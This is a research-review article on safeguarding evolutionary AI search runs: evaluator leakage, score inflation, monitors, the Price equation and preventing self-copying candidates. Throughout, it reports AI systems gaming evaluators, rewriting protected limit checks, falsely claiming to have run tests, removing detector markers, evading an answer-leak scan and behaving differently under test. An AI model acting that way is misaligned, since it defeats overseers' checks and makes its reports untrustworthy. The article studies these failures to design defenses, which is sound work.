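An evaluator has to return a score, which reveals something about the hidden data even if the evaluator returns nothing else. In three of the experiments that agents ran on their own, they tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases from their scores and other returned results, but all three attempts failed. One agent claimed to have reproduced the packing sequences, but only 1.1% of its values matched, compared with about 1.2% expected from guessing at random among the 81 possible item sizes.

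A rough calculation shows how much the scores could have revealed. The hidden set had 100 sequences of 120 items, and recording all of their sizes takes

100 × 120 × log₂ 81 ≈ 76,000 bits.

A run returned about 90 scores. Even at full 64-bit precision, they hold fewer than 6,000 bits in total, too few to identify an arbitrary set of sequences. But programs usually generate such test data from a seed, a single starting number. If the seed has 32 bits and the agent knows how the generator works, one or two precise scores may be enough to confirm the right guess. This explains why some agents tried different seeds, and it is a reason to draw the seed at random from a very large range and store it with the hidden data.

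A candidate needs fewer scores to work out a smaller secret. In the repeated equation runs, one agent submitted a series of trial frequencies and used the returned error to choose the next one. It started doing this at its 54th submission and had reached 0.77605 by its 107th, when the true value was about 0.77606. This was a legitimate way to do the task, but the same method would work on a number that the experimenter wanted to keep secret, and withholding printed output would not prevent it. Rounding the score and limiting the number of submissions would slow it down.

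### When the model that writes candidates may see the answers

A run sometimes has to give the variation operator more information than it gives the candidates. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve an agent's harness, the code that provides the agent's tools, memory and instructions. The harness was the candidate, and a fixed language model used it to carry out tasks. The editing model could read the expected answers and scores for 160 practice tasks to find out why a harness failed.

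The harness itself received none of this. Each run used a read-only snapshot of the harness, a fresh workspace, and a version of the task without the answers or scoring information. The scorers and the rules for combining scores stayed on the host machine. A harness therefore could not look up an answer during a task or change itself between tasks.

A read-only snapshot does not help if the editing model has already written the answers into the harness. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by freezing the final harness and testing it on 448 other tasks, where answers copied from the practice tasks would not help. They returned none of the results to the editing model, so the test could not leak anything into the search. However, the editing model still judged its progress by practice scores during the search, so the final test could expose a harness that relied on copied answers but could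 not stop it from replacing a better one.

Some tasks also required searching the web, where an agent might find the benchmark's own answers. Huang and colleagues scanned everything the agents retrieved for known patterns and set the score to zero when they confirmed a match. They found attempts to evade this scan with one of the nine models, MiniMax M3. The scan could be evaded because, like the keyword blocklist in the EPLB task, it looked for known patterns. The host had kept a full record of what each agent did, which allowed an AI-assisted audit to identify the affected trials, and those scores were also set to zero.

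### Locks inside the candidate's own code

Marking a program's editable blocks protects the fixed code around them only if something enforces the marking. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run without such enforcement.

Each candidate was a policy for choosing which parts of the KV cache to keep. The KV cache is the working memory that a language model builds up as it reads a text. A policy had to discard most of it, often 83% or 88%, and its score measured how well the model could still answer questions about the text. The model scored 95.7 with its full memory, so a policy that discarded nothing would score far better than any real solution unless the evaluator checked how much it had kept.

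At first the evaluator did not check whether policies stayed within the limit on how much they could keep. Two runs produced policies that kept everything, and both scored 95.6. When Poudel and colleagues enforced the limit and tested the same policies again, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

For a later series of runs, the researchers moved the step that enforces the limit out of the editable block. Markers and a code comment identified the step as protected. In a run of 1,500 rounds, the best candidate at round 1,073 legitimately scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a candidate scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The language model had rewritten the protected step, and the new policy again discarded nothing.

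The version of OpenEvolve that ran this search did not enforce the markers when it applied the language model's edits. Its standard prompt didn't mention them either, so the model may have had no indication that part of the file was off limits. Another edit in the same run cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to five. Ordinary mistakes can damage the skeleton, so it needs an enforced lock even if no edit ever raises a score unfairly.

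Poudel and colleagues propose a fix of about ten lines that rejects any edit outside the marked block, and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule. The evaluator should also check how much memory each policy keeps and treat a violation as invalid output. A low score would not be enough, because the candidate could stay in the archive and become a parent. A stronger option would be for the evaluator to insert only the candidate's editable block into its own clean copy of the program, so that changes elsewhere in the file have no effect. The block would still need to run in a separate process from the scorer, because code can interfere with its surroundings while it runs.

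*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends restricting edits to prevent candidates from gaming the score, based on trials of three search systems on ten problems in computer systems research. This makes sense because a model that rewrites a whole file has more opportunities to change something it shouldn't. But small edits don't guarantee protection, since the language model in the KV-cache run was proposing edits to parts of the file and one of them still reached the protected step.

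#### A detector that depended on the candidate

A check can also fail if the candidate controls the evidence. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported that some of the self-modifying agents in their Darwin Gödel Machine claimed to have run tests that they had never run. The researchers wrote a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs, and used the system to evolve agents without this fault. One variant removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the detector wrongly reported success.

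The variant changed only its own logging, so protecting the detector's code would not have stopped it. The fix is to record an agent's actions from outside, with code that the agent can't edit. AgentDiscover does this to track its candidates' ancestry. An agent declares which earlier programs it built on, and the system separately determines from the session record which ones the agent actually retrieved.

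### How one inflated score takes over

An evolutionary run uses scores to choose which candidates become parents, so an inflated score affects every later generation, whereas in a test of a single program it produces only one wrong result.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* introduces Vesper, another search system built on coding agents. Vesper's settings show how fast this can happen. It has five islands with up to five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top 20% of programs by score, which is one program on a full island, and the other 30% from the rest.

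Suppose that this one program has an inflated score, that all its descendants inherit the fault, and that each of them replaces an honest program. If k of the five programs have the fault, the probability that the next parent is one of them is

0.7 + 0.3 × (k − 1)/4.

This gives 0.70 for one faulty program, 0.775 for two, 0.85 for three and 0.925 for four. The expected number of new candidates before the fault fills the island is

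1/0.70 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5.

About five new candidates are enough to take over an island, and Vesper's runs produced hundreds. Migration then copies the best-scoring programs to neighbouring islands. Vesper's task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best valid results are about 2.636, while some inflated scores were above 10 billion, so programs with valid scores can't regain their places by improving.

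A long run can produce an inflated score even if such scores are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 has an inflated score, a run of 450 candidates has a 36% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

This is a worst case because it assumes that every descendant inherits the fault. A coding agent can rewrite a program thoroughly enough to remove the fault, and other islands may keep programs without it for a while. But such a loss did occur in the KV-cache run, where the search discarded its best result, a policy with a genuine score of 90.7.

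#### A second agent before parenthood

Vesper's safeguard is a second coding agent that reads each candidate's code after the evaluation. It decides whether the candidate really solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and a candidate that fails this review can't become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering* reports two runs for each combination of settings:

| Model writing the candidates | Access to records of earlier attempts | Share of candidates flagged |
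|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | no | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | yes | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | no | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | yes | 0% |

The weaker model did all the reviewing, including for candidates written by the stronger one. The paper gives no error rate for these reviews, so they may have flagged some legitimate candidates and missed some gaming. But the difference between the models also appears in the runs without a review, where the inflated scores above 10 billion came only from the stronger model and the weaker one never exceeded the known best.

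This counts against Poudel and colleagues' suggestion that models with stronger reasoning will be more likely to respect an unenforced lock. They may well be right about accidental edits, but with Vesper the more capable model exploited the evaluator more often. The same pattern limits what the AgenticEvolve audit can show, because all three of its models were small, inexpensive versions.

The review's benefit for the search is less clear. The paper credits it with improving the stronger model's results, but the reported best valid scores don't support this. Without access to earlier attempts, the stronger model reached 2.63599 both with and without the review. With access, it reached 2.63110 with the review and 2.63599 without it. The weaker model also did worse with the review. Without access to earlier attempts, it reached 2.62721 with the review and 2.63586 without it. The paper suggests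 that checking used part of a fixed budget and left less for the search. With only two runs per setting, differences this small may be due to chance.

A simpler check, a limit on the score, would have caught the most extreme cases. When the researchers compared the runs without a review, they excluded every score above 3, which is well above the score of any known packing. If the evaluator had applied this limit during the run, candidates above it would never have become parents. A second agent is more useful when gaming produces a believable score, such as the 0.201 in the EPLB task.

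The timing of a check matters as much as its method. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenEvolve does not test programs for correctness between scoring them and adding them to its archive, while ShinkaEvolve, a similar system, lets only correct programs take part in evolution. If researchers find a faulty candidate only after the run, they can correct the published score, as Poudel and colleagues did, but the run has already used part of its budget on that candidate's descendants.

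### What isolation cannot correct

Isolating an evaluator does not correct mistakes in its measure or show how a candidate behaves when it is not under test. In the signal task, the measure rewards smooth outputs, so it penalises the true signal for its natural fluctuations. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the exact answer scores 0.727 even with the corrected evaluator. The best results from the five search systems they compared ranged from 0.7286 to 0.7948, all higher than the exact answer's score. They left the measure unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier work. With this measure, selection can favour outputs that are smoother than the real signal, however well the run protects the evaluator.

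## What a protected evaluator can still reward, and how to test for it

An evaluator that nobody has tampered with can reward persistence as easily as it can reward an overly smooth signal. A candidate may behave differently during testing, persuade the judge to score it highly, or be hard for the variation operator to damage. The scores can look normal in each case, so experimenters also need to check whether the high scorers are the candidates that leave descendants.

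### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and mutate. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and therefore replicate faster. To study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates without this advantage interfering, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from improving. After every mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

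Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise. The test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, and in the normal environment they replicated faster than before.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but rates kept climbing because organisms now randomly performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test.

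A simplified calculation shows why this paid. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability q on any occasion. It passes one test with probability 1 − q, and afterwards it enjoys the benefit a fraction q of the time. Its expected gain is proportional to

q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. If the organism had to pass nine independent tests, the expression would become q(1 − q)⁹. The best q would then be 0.1 and the gain about 0.039. More testing therefore shrinks the reward for hiding a behaviour, but some reward always remains.

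Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. His scoring code had been sound throughout. The weakness was that organisms could behave differently in the test than in the rest of their lives, and he fixed it by no longer relying on the test. The Z80 programs that skipped copying when they had no partner exploited the same kind of weakness.

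In a run like FunSearch, a candidate executes only during evaluation, so it cannot behave differently elsewhere until somebody deploys the winner. Agents that keep working between evaluations can behave differently then, so the equivalent of Ofria's last repair is to count copies wherever the agents run.

### Scores that depend on judgement

Many qualities, such as whether an explanation is helpful, have no simple automatic test, so people or language models judge them. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models what happens when candidates can gain by deceiving the judge. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris calls this allocation "fitness". It corresponds to s in w = s + c. The model has no c because humans decide which programs run.

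The result about deception rests on four premises:

1. Fitness is a sum, f = f_u + f_d. The first part comes from genuine usefulness and the second from things unrelated to usefulness, such as deceiving or manipulating the evaluator.
2. Neither part can be negative, and each has a ceiling.
3. Programs can approach both ceilings at once, so the highest reachable fitness is the sum of the two ceilings.
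4. Every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies.

Harris proves from these premises that the population's average usefulness and average deception, measured by their contributions to fitness, both converge to their ceilings. The proof needs the fourth premise because, without it, descendants can be worse than their parents in every generation, and fitness can even fall to zero. The premise ensures that locked copies of the fittest programs eventually outgrow everything else, so average fitness approaches the maximum. Average deception must then approach its ceiling, because any shortfall would keep average fitness below the maximum by at least the same amount.

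An archive that keeps its best programs unchanged does something similar to locking, so the fourth premise is less unusual than it sounds. The third premise, that a program gives up no usefulness by becoming more deceptive, is more doubtful. Harris warns in the discussion that selection on the sum will lead to "suboptimal utility and higher deception", but under the third premise usefulness also reaches its ceiling, and it suffers only if there is a trade-off between the two.

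Suppose there is a trade-off between being useful and impressing the judge. An honest program has f_u = 1.0 and f_d = 0. Another program puts some of its capacity into impressing the judge and has f_u = 0.8 and f_d = 0.3. Its total is 1.1, so it wins and the population becomes less useful. If impressing the judge added only 0.1, its total would be 0.9 and the honest program would win. Selection therefore favours deception only when the judge rewards it by more than the usefulness lost.

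#### Whether objective criteria help

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, but it would not stop reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

That claim is correct but narrow, because the proof doesn't depend on f_d representing deception. Anything unrelated to usefulness that adds to fitness, within the same limits, will also rise to its maximum. Replacing a human judge with an automatic test changes what f_d contains but not the rest of the argument.

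Automatic tests can also reward unwanted behavior. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case in which GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. Ofria's test was also fully automatic, and it still led to organisms that concealed what they could do. Using an objective criterion avoids the risk that a human judge will be deceived, but programs can still gain an advantage by behaving well only when observed.

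A language model used as a judge is independent of humans but not objective, since a candidate can gain from text the model happens to favour. The same problem affects safeguards such as the reviewing agent in Vesper. That agent can bar a candidate from becoming a parent, so selection will favour code that the agent judges honest, whether or not the code is.

The better argument for objective criteria is that people can fix them. An experimenter who finds a faulty test can correct it and score every candidate again, whereas a human judge's tendency to favour confident prose is much harder to correct. In the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs.

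Harris's result is a theorem about a simplified model and is not supported by experiments. That model excludes communication between programs and merging of their code, whereas a language model given several past programs in its prompt can combine them freely.

### Code that spreads because it is hard to damage

A candidate can also leave more descendants than expected from its score if the variation operator rarely harms it. Researchers know this effect best from genetic programming, an older method of evolving programs. Its main operator, crossover, swaps blocks of code between two parents and often breaks something. Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that has no effect, such as a long block of instructions that runs only if an always-false condition is true. This growth is called bloat. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) shows a program with the maximum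 score that contained 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 had any effect.

Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, explain how useless code can be an advantage. They define a program's effective fitness as

f_e = f − f × p_c × p_d × (C_e / C_a).

- f is the program's ordinary fitness, here its score.
- p_c is the probability that the program undergoes crossover.
- p_d is the probability that a crossover in its active code makes it worse.
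- C_e is the length of its active code, and C_a is its total length.

The subtracted term is the loss to crossover. Useless code makes C_a larger, so a smaller share of crossovers hits useful code. If programs get descendants in proportion to their score, effective fitness determines how common the program will be in the next generation.

Take p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, and compare two programs with the same amount of active code:

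| Program | Score | Active instructions | All instructions | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 × (1 − 0.72) = 2.80 |
| Padded | 9 | 50 | 200 | 9 × (1 − 0.18) = 7.38 |

The padded program has the lower score, and the evaluator has measured it correctly, but it leaves 2.6 times as many working descendants.

The formula can even favour a program that loses a useful part. A program with a score of 10, 50 active instructions and 100 in total has an effective fitness of 6.40. If it drops 20 active instructions and its score falls to 9, its effective fitness rises to 6.57. Nordin and Banzhaf call this undesirable in most situations, and their remedy is a penalty on total length, P × C_a. In the table, any P above about 0.031 puts the lean program ahead again. But at that rate, adding 100 instructions lowers a program's score by about three points, so a longer program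 that is better might not survive. FunSearch avoids this problem because, within a group, it favours shorter programs only among those with identical results.

#### How far the explanation holds

*Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) describes the protective account of bloat as still prominent, but protection may not be the main cause. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested the account and found it incomplete. It attributes bloat primarily to how fitness is distributed among possible programs. If most programs with a given score are long, a search will drift towards long programs even if padding protects nothing.

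An experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) supports protection against mutation as at least one cause of bloat. Bloat improved fitness when each program could mutate only once, but gave no advantage when each instruction could mutate separately. This is expected, because a single random mutation always affects useful code in a program of 50 useful instructions, but does so only a quarter of the time if the program also contains 150 useless ones. If every instruction has a 1% chance of mutating, the chance that at least one of the 50 useful instructions mutates is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), however many useless ones there are.

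Changing how variation works may therefore be better than removing the padding. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports earlier findings that pruning useless code in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse, supposedly because the padding had protected good code too. Leaving the padding in also has a drawback. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that programs are harder to improve when they are hard to damage.

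A genome can be protected by useless code, but also by having mutated neighbours that are nearly as good as it is. Harris describes a biological model of this second effect, known as "survival of the flattest". In a version with two dimensions of variation, a population on a fitness peak of height 1, as wide as a typical mutation is large, is multiplied by 0.38 each generation because so many offspring fall off the peak. A population on a peak half as high but ten times as wide is multiplied by 0.45, so it outcompetes the first. Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed the prediction.

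None of these studies used a language model as the variation operator, so the crossover formula may not apply to one. A language model reads the code it edits and can delete obvious padding, but selection will still favour whatever survives its edits. For example, a comment that led the model to leave a block alone would help that block spread without changing the score.

### Checking selection with the Price equation

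The Price equation, which the biologist George Price derived around 1970, splits the change in any average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

To check whether selection follows the score, let z be a candidate's score. The terms are then as follows:

- Δz̄ is the change in the average score from the parents to their descendants.
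- w is a candidate's relative reproduction: its number of descendants divided by the average number. It always averages 1, unlike the absolute w in w = s + c.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of reproduction and score, which is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. This is the selection term. It is positive if higher scorers tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they leave fewer.
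- Δz is the average score of a candidate's descendants minus the candidate's own score.
- E(w Δz) is the average of those differences, weighted by reproduction. This is the transmission term, and it captures what the variation operator did.

The equation follows from these definitions. The descendants' average score is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

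Here is a generation of four candidates, one of which copies itself:

| Candidate | Score z | Descendants from the selector | Own copies | w | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +8 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +16 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +16 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The average score is 70, and the average of w × z is (90 + 40 + 30 + 100)/4 = 65, so the selection term is 65 − 70 = −5. The transmission term is (8 + 8 + 8 + 0)/4 = +6. The average score therefore rises from 70 to 71. A chart of it would show progress, even though selection lowers the average and the improvement comes entirely from the variation operator.

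If the experimenter's records contain only the selector's four descendants, the selection term is +10. The result is only as accurate as the count of descendants. The equation also doesn't forecast the next generation because, as Gardner stresses, it is a mathematical identity.

The count should also include candidates that survive to the next step. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so surviving counts as much as leaving one offspring. With this definition, the selection term also includes an old candidate that stays in the archive because of one lucky score.

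#### What the covariance misses

A copier that scores as well as its rivals does not show up in the covariance with the score, because its extra descendants have the same score as everyone else's. To find it, the experimenter has to choose another z, such as 1 for candidates that copy themselves and 0 for the rest. Even then, the effect is small at first. Suppose copiers are 1% of the population and leave an average of 1.6 descendants each, against 1.5 for the others. The covariance is about 0.0007, so the copiers' share rises from 1% to 1.07% in a generation. In an archive of 70 programs, random variation would completely hide this increase.

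A covariance between a trait and fitness also doesn't show that the trait causes the fitness. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* notes that a hidden factor can affect both. If long programs leave more descendants, their length may protect them, or they may all descend from one ancestor that was successful for another reason. Changing the trait in some candidates and leaving the others alone would help distinguish these explanations.

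Averages can also mislead. In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong monitored evolutionary searches as they ran, using an extended version of Price's equation with a separate term for each variation operator. In 100 runs with one kind of mutation, the average effects of crossover and mutation were both close to zero, and selection seemed to account for all the progress. But the spread of the effects showed that crossover was producing many offspring far better or far worse than their parents, and the search depended on the exceptional ones. Bassett and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the variance too. Variance also matters when testing for persistence, which may begin with one unusual candidate that hardly changes the average.

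### Neutral shadow runs

Some candidates spread by luck. If parents are chosen at random from a population of constant size 70, a single new variant has a 1 in 70 chance of eventually taking over, so some variant will take over during a long run. Takeovers are evidence of an advantage only if they happen more often, or last longer, than expected by chance.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured what chance allows with a "neutral shadow". They applied it to Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, and reproduce once they have collected enough resources. The shadow works like this:

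1. Whenever an agent is born in the real run, the shadow picks a parent at random, with equal probability, from its own population. The child inherits the parent's genotype unless it mutates, and the mutation rate is the same as in the real run.
2. Whenever an agent dies in the real run, the shadow removes one of its own members at random.
3. In both runs, a counter records how many time steps each genotype has existed.

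The two runs have the same births and deaths at the same times, but in the shadow run, a genotype's behavior has no effect on whether it spreads or lasts. The researchers then compare the counters from the two runs. The threshold is the lifetime at which the two distributions cross, and a genotype that lasts longer than that probably does so because of some advantage. In one Echo run, the threshold was about 210,000 steps.

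When Echo's agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive, their genotypes lasted about as long as the shadow's, so their persistence was no evidence of adaptation. When agents interacted often and needed more resources, their genotypes clearly outlasted the shadow's. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* used the same method to set a threshold of 50 individuals for Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem. Earlier studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10.

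#### Adapting the shadow to an AI run

The members of Echo's shadow are labels that never execute. Such a shadow shows how far a candidate could spread by luck, but not why a candidate in the real run spread further. A self-copying program and an excellent solution would both exceed the threshold.

*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a control in which simulated agents live and act. Births and deaths happen when they did in the original run, but chance determines which agents become parents and which die, so the agents still cannot reproduce on their own. To test for persistence, an experimenter would have to run all candidates as usual, randomise only the selector's choice of parents, and leave every other route open. The score then has no influence on reproduction. If something still spreads much further than in a shadow made of labels, it must be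 copying itself, surviving variation unusually well or using some other route around the selector.

Such a run could miss copying that requires a skilled candidate, because a search with random parents is poor and might never produce one. Starting from the final population of a normal run would reduce this problem. The run would also miss a candidate that copies itself only after a high score if high scores became rare.

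The experimenter also has to decide in advance what to count. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, since their statistics don't directly register new kinds of component. Counting whole programs would miss a copied fragment that spreads through many different programs, or a file that spreads outside the genome. Results can also depend on how activity is measured. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a simulated medium, two versions of the system showed more evolutionary activity than the basic one, but less activity per unit of mass.

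Each new system also needs its own shadow, which makes results hard to compare. *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) proposed a general shadow that needs only the population size, reproduction rate, mutation rate and genome size. It closely matched the shadows built specifically for two simple models. But it assumes that the genome has a fixed number of positions, each with a fixed set of possible values, and evolving code has neither.

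### Proposed thresholds for evolvability

These methods measure one run at a time, and none of the proposals discussed here would have a regulator require them. In a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh called for an "evolvability risk assessment" as part of existing AI risk management. They argue that current frameworks mainly assess what a system can do and how people intend to use it, and so can miss the point at which a single system becomes a population of variants under selection. To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run without a reset.

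The assessment would look for the five properties of a working evolutionary loop, from autonomous replication to access to an outside environment. Developers of high-impact agent systems would also have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory states, tools, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. Release would depend on conditions set in advance:

- no acquisition of cloud computing by the system on its own
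- no unsupervised self-deployment
- signed agent variants that the developer can revoke
- sandboxed execution
- independent logs of high-risk tool use
- shutdown tests specified beforehand

The letter asks for measurable thresholds but contains no numbers. Its conditions are yes-or-no rules, and it presents no data on how well they would work. An auditor with a complete lineage record could calculate some of the missing numbers, such as the share of descendants that arose outside the selector or the covariance between score and realised reproduction, and a regulator could set a limit on either.

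The records would have to come from outside the agents and cover running instances as well as versions. A signature on a variant reveals unauthorised changes to it, but an exact copy carries the same valid signature. To catch the copy, the system would need to require separate permission for each instance it starts.

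## Denying candidates the power to copy, spawn or choose parents

An exact copy passes every check that the original passed, so preventing unauthorised copies works better than looking for them afterwards. Under this safeguard, only the run's trusted program may create candidates. It picks the parents, calls the variation operator, records the new candidate in the archive and starts it. In the model w = s + c, this keeps c, the copies a candidate makes of itself, at zero. The safeguard does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

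### Five separate powers

A candidate can affect its own reproduction in five ways, and a run can block some of them while leaving others open.

| Power | How a run removes it | What a candidate can do if it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying its own code | Allow no writing to any place from which another program runs | Leave copies that something else may execute |
| Starting a process | Block new processes, and give out no credentials for cloud machines or agent launchers | Run copies that outlast its evaluation |
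| Writing to the archive | Make the archive read-only for candidates | Enter itself many times, or under a false parent |
| Choosing parents | Run the selector elsewhere, and let the server assign identities | Nominate itself, or pose as a better candidate |
| Influencing the variation operator | Limit what the operator sees (this only reduces the power) | Supply text that the operator carries into successors |

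Copying is harder to forbid than spawning or choosing parents. A program can print its own text without opening its own file, and disabling the copy instructions in the Z80 soup only delayed the emergence of programs that copied themselves. But a copy does nothing until something executes it, so designers should limit where candidates can write instead of trying to detect copying.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* shows how an environment can block one way of copying while leaving another open. Its organisms are language models with about 1.2 million parameters, designed to reproduce. Each has a genome of program text. Running this text produces a training program, and the text is also the data used to train a new model. The environment, called the box, then samples the offspring's genome from that model, and sampling errors act as mutations. The box prevents an offspring from copying its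 parent's model file, so replication has to go through the genome.

A candidate that is blocked from starting processes on its own machine can still copy itself if it has a key to a cloud account, which lets it start a copy on another machine, or if it can ask a second agent to launch one. Some candidates need helper processes for legitimate work, such as compiling code. The trusted program can start these and keep a record of which processes exist and which candidate each one belongs to.

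A candidate that can write to the archive can get more offspring without copying itself. Suppose a selector picks parents at random from an archive of 70 records. A candidate with one record has a 1.4% chance of being the next parent. If it adds nine duplicate records, its chance rises to 10/79, or about 13%. AgentDiscover's server prevents this by making every entry itself.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't choose themselves as parents, but they write their own successors, which gives them a great deal of power over variation. Researchers can't take that power away if they want self-modifying agents. Even in a search without self-modifying agents, the language model has to read a parent's code to improve it, and anything in that code may affect what the model writes.

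### Comments that the language model keeps copying

Suppose a candidate's code contains a useless comment. The run puts the code in a prompt for the language model that writes new candidates, and the model copies the comment into the next program. Later prompts include that program, and the model copies the comment again.

A rough model shows when such a comment would spread. Let p be the share of programs that contain it, and let each prompt show k programs, chosen without regard to the comment. If at least one of them has the comment, the language model carries it over with probability r. The share in the next generation is then

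p′ = r × [1 − (1 − p)^k],

which is close to r × k × p while the comment is rare. The comment therefore spreads if r × k is greater than 1. With r = 0.8 and one program per prompt, it loses a fifth of its share each generation. With two programs per prompt, its share grows by a factor of about 1.6 at first and levels off at 75%, although it never affects the score.

The comment persists but doesn't self-replicate, because self-replication requires a candidate to cause copies of itself through its own operation. The comment is only part of a candidate, and the language model would copy it even if the evaluator had never run the program.

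Outside help doesn't by itself rule out self-replication. The box in *Self-Replicating Language Models* carries out part of reproduction, but it applies the same rules to every organism and never determines what an offspring will be. The paper contrasts this with a genetic algorithm, in which an external program copies and mutates the candidates. A search that uses a language model to write candidates is much closer to the genetic algorithm.

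The strongest objection is that a comment in a candidate's code can contain an instruction to preserve that comment. If the model follows the instruction, the comment relies on the model to copy it, much as Tierra's parasites relied on a neighbour's copying routine. It would then be reasonable to call the comment a replicator, but the candidate would still be only its carrier, as long as the model rewrote the rest of the program.

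A candidate is self-replicating if something it does causes the whole candidate to be reproduced. In a run that evolves prompts, each candidate is a text that acts when a model reads it, so a prompt is self-replicating if it makes the model that writes successors reproduce it in full. A program is also self-replicating if, while running, it writes a note that leads the model to output the same program again. If the model reproduces only the note, the note has replicated but the program has not.

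In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry warns against seeing selfishness in cases like this. He argues that poodles are fluffy because people like fluffy poodles, and that saying poodle genes manipulate human taste adds nothing. This argument works for a comment that survives because the experimenter wants well-documented code, but it is less convincing if the comment survives because of a tendency in the language model that nobody chose.

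The evidence for this route is indirect. Researchers have observed text spreading between agents through messages and memory files, but they had evolved that text to spread. The spread of a useless comment through a scored run is an inference, and r = 0.8 is an illustrative value. An experimenter could measure r by adding a meaningless comment to one archived program and counting how often the comment appears in new candidates when the prompt includes that program.

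The simplest countermeasure is to strip comments from code before showing it to the model. This removes useful explanations, and messages can still be hidden in variable names and text strings. The trusted program can also replace a candidate's notes with a summary written from its own records. Showing the model one program at a time would also stop a neutral comment from multiplying, but would prevent the model from combining ideas from several programs.

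### The broadcast architecture

Researchers in molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build things atom by atom, faced a similar problem decades ago. They wanted machines that could build more machines without the risk of copies spreading out of control. Most early designs for self-replicating machines, including a lunar factory proposed for NASA in 1980, stored the full plans inside the replicating system.

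*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an alternative called the broadcast architecture. A central computer keeps the plans and transmits instructions to many constructors, which carry out each step as it arrives. The constructors don't store the plans and can't work without the transmission, which is why Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe". The design also makes the constructors simpler and lets the operator switch them quickly to building something new. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins.

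Merkle also helped revise safety guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop co-sponsored by the Foresight Institute. The version the institute published in 2000 recommends that devices depend on broadcast transmissions to replicate, that they need an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, that they have termination dates, and that replicating systems produce audit trails. The guidelines also call for encrypting a device's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it instead of producing a slightly different device on which selection could act.

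#### How far the analogy carries to software

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that has the machinery to build a device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to interpret them. The broadcast architecture removes the instructions from the device. A candidate in an evolutionary AI run consists of instructions, so the run has to withhold the machinery instead. The candidate keeps its genome but has no machinery for turning a copy into a new member of the run.

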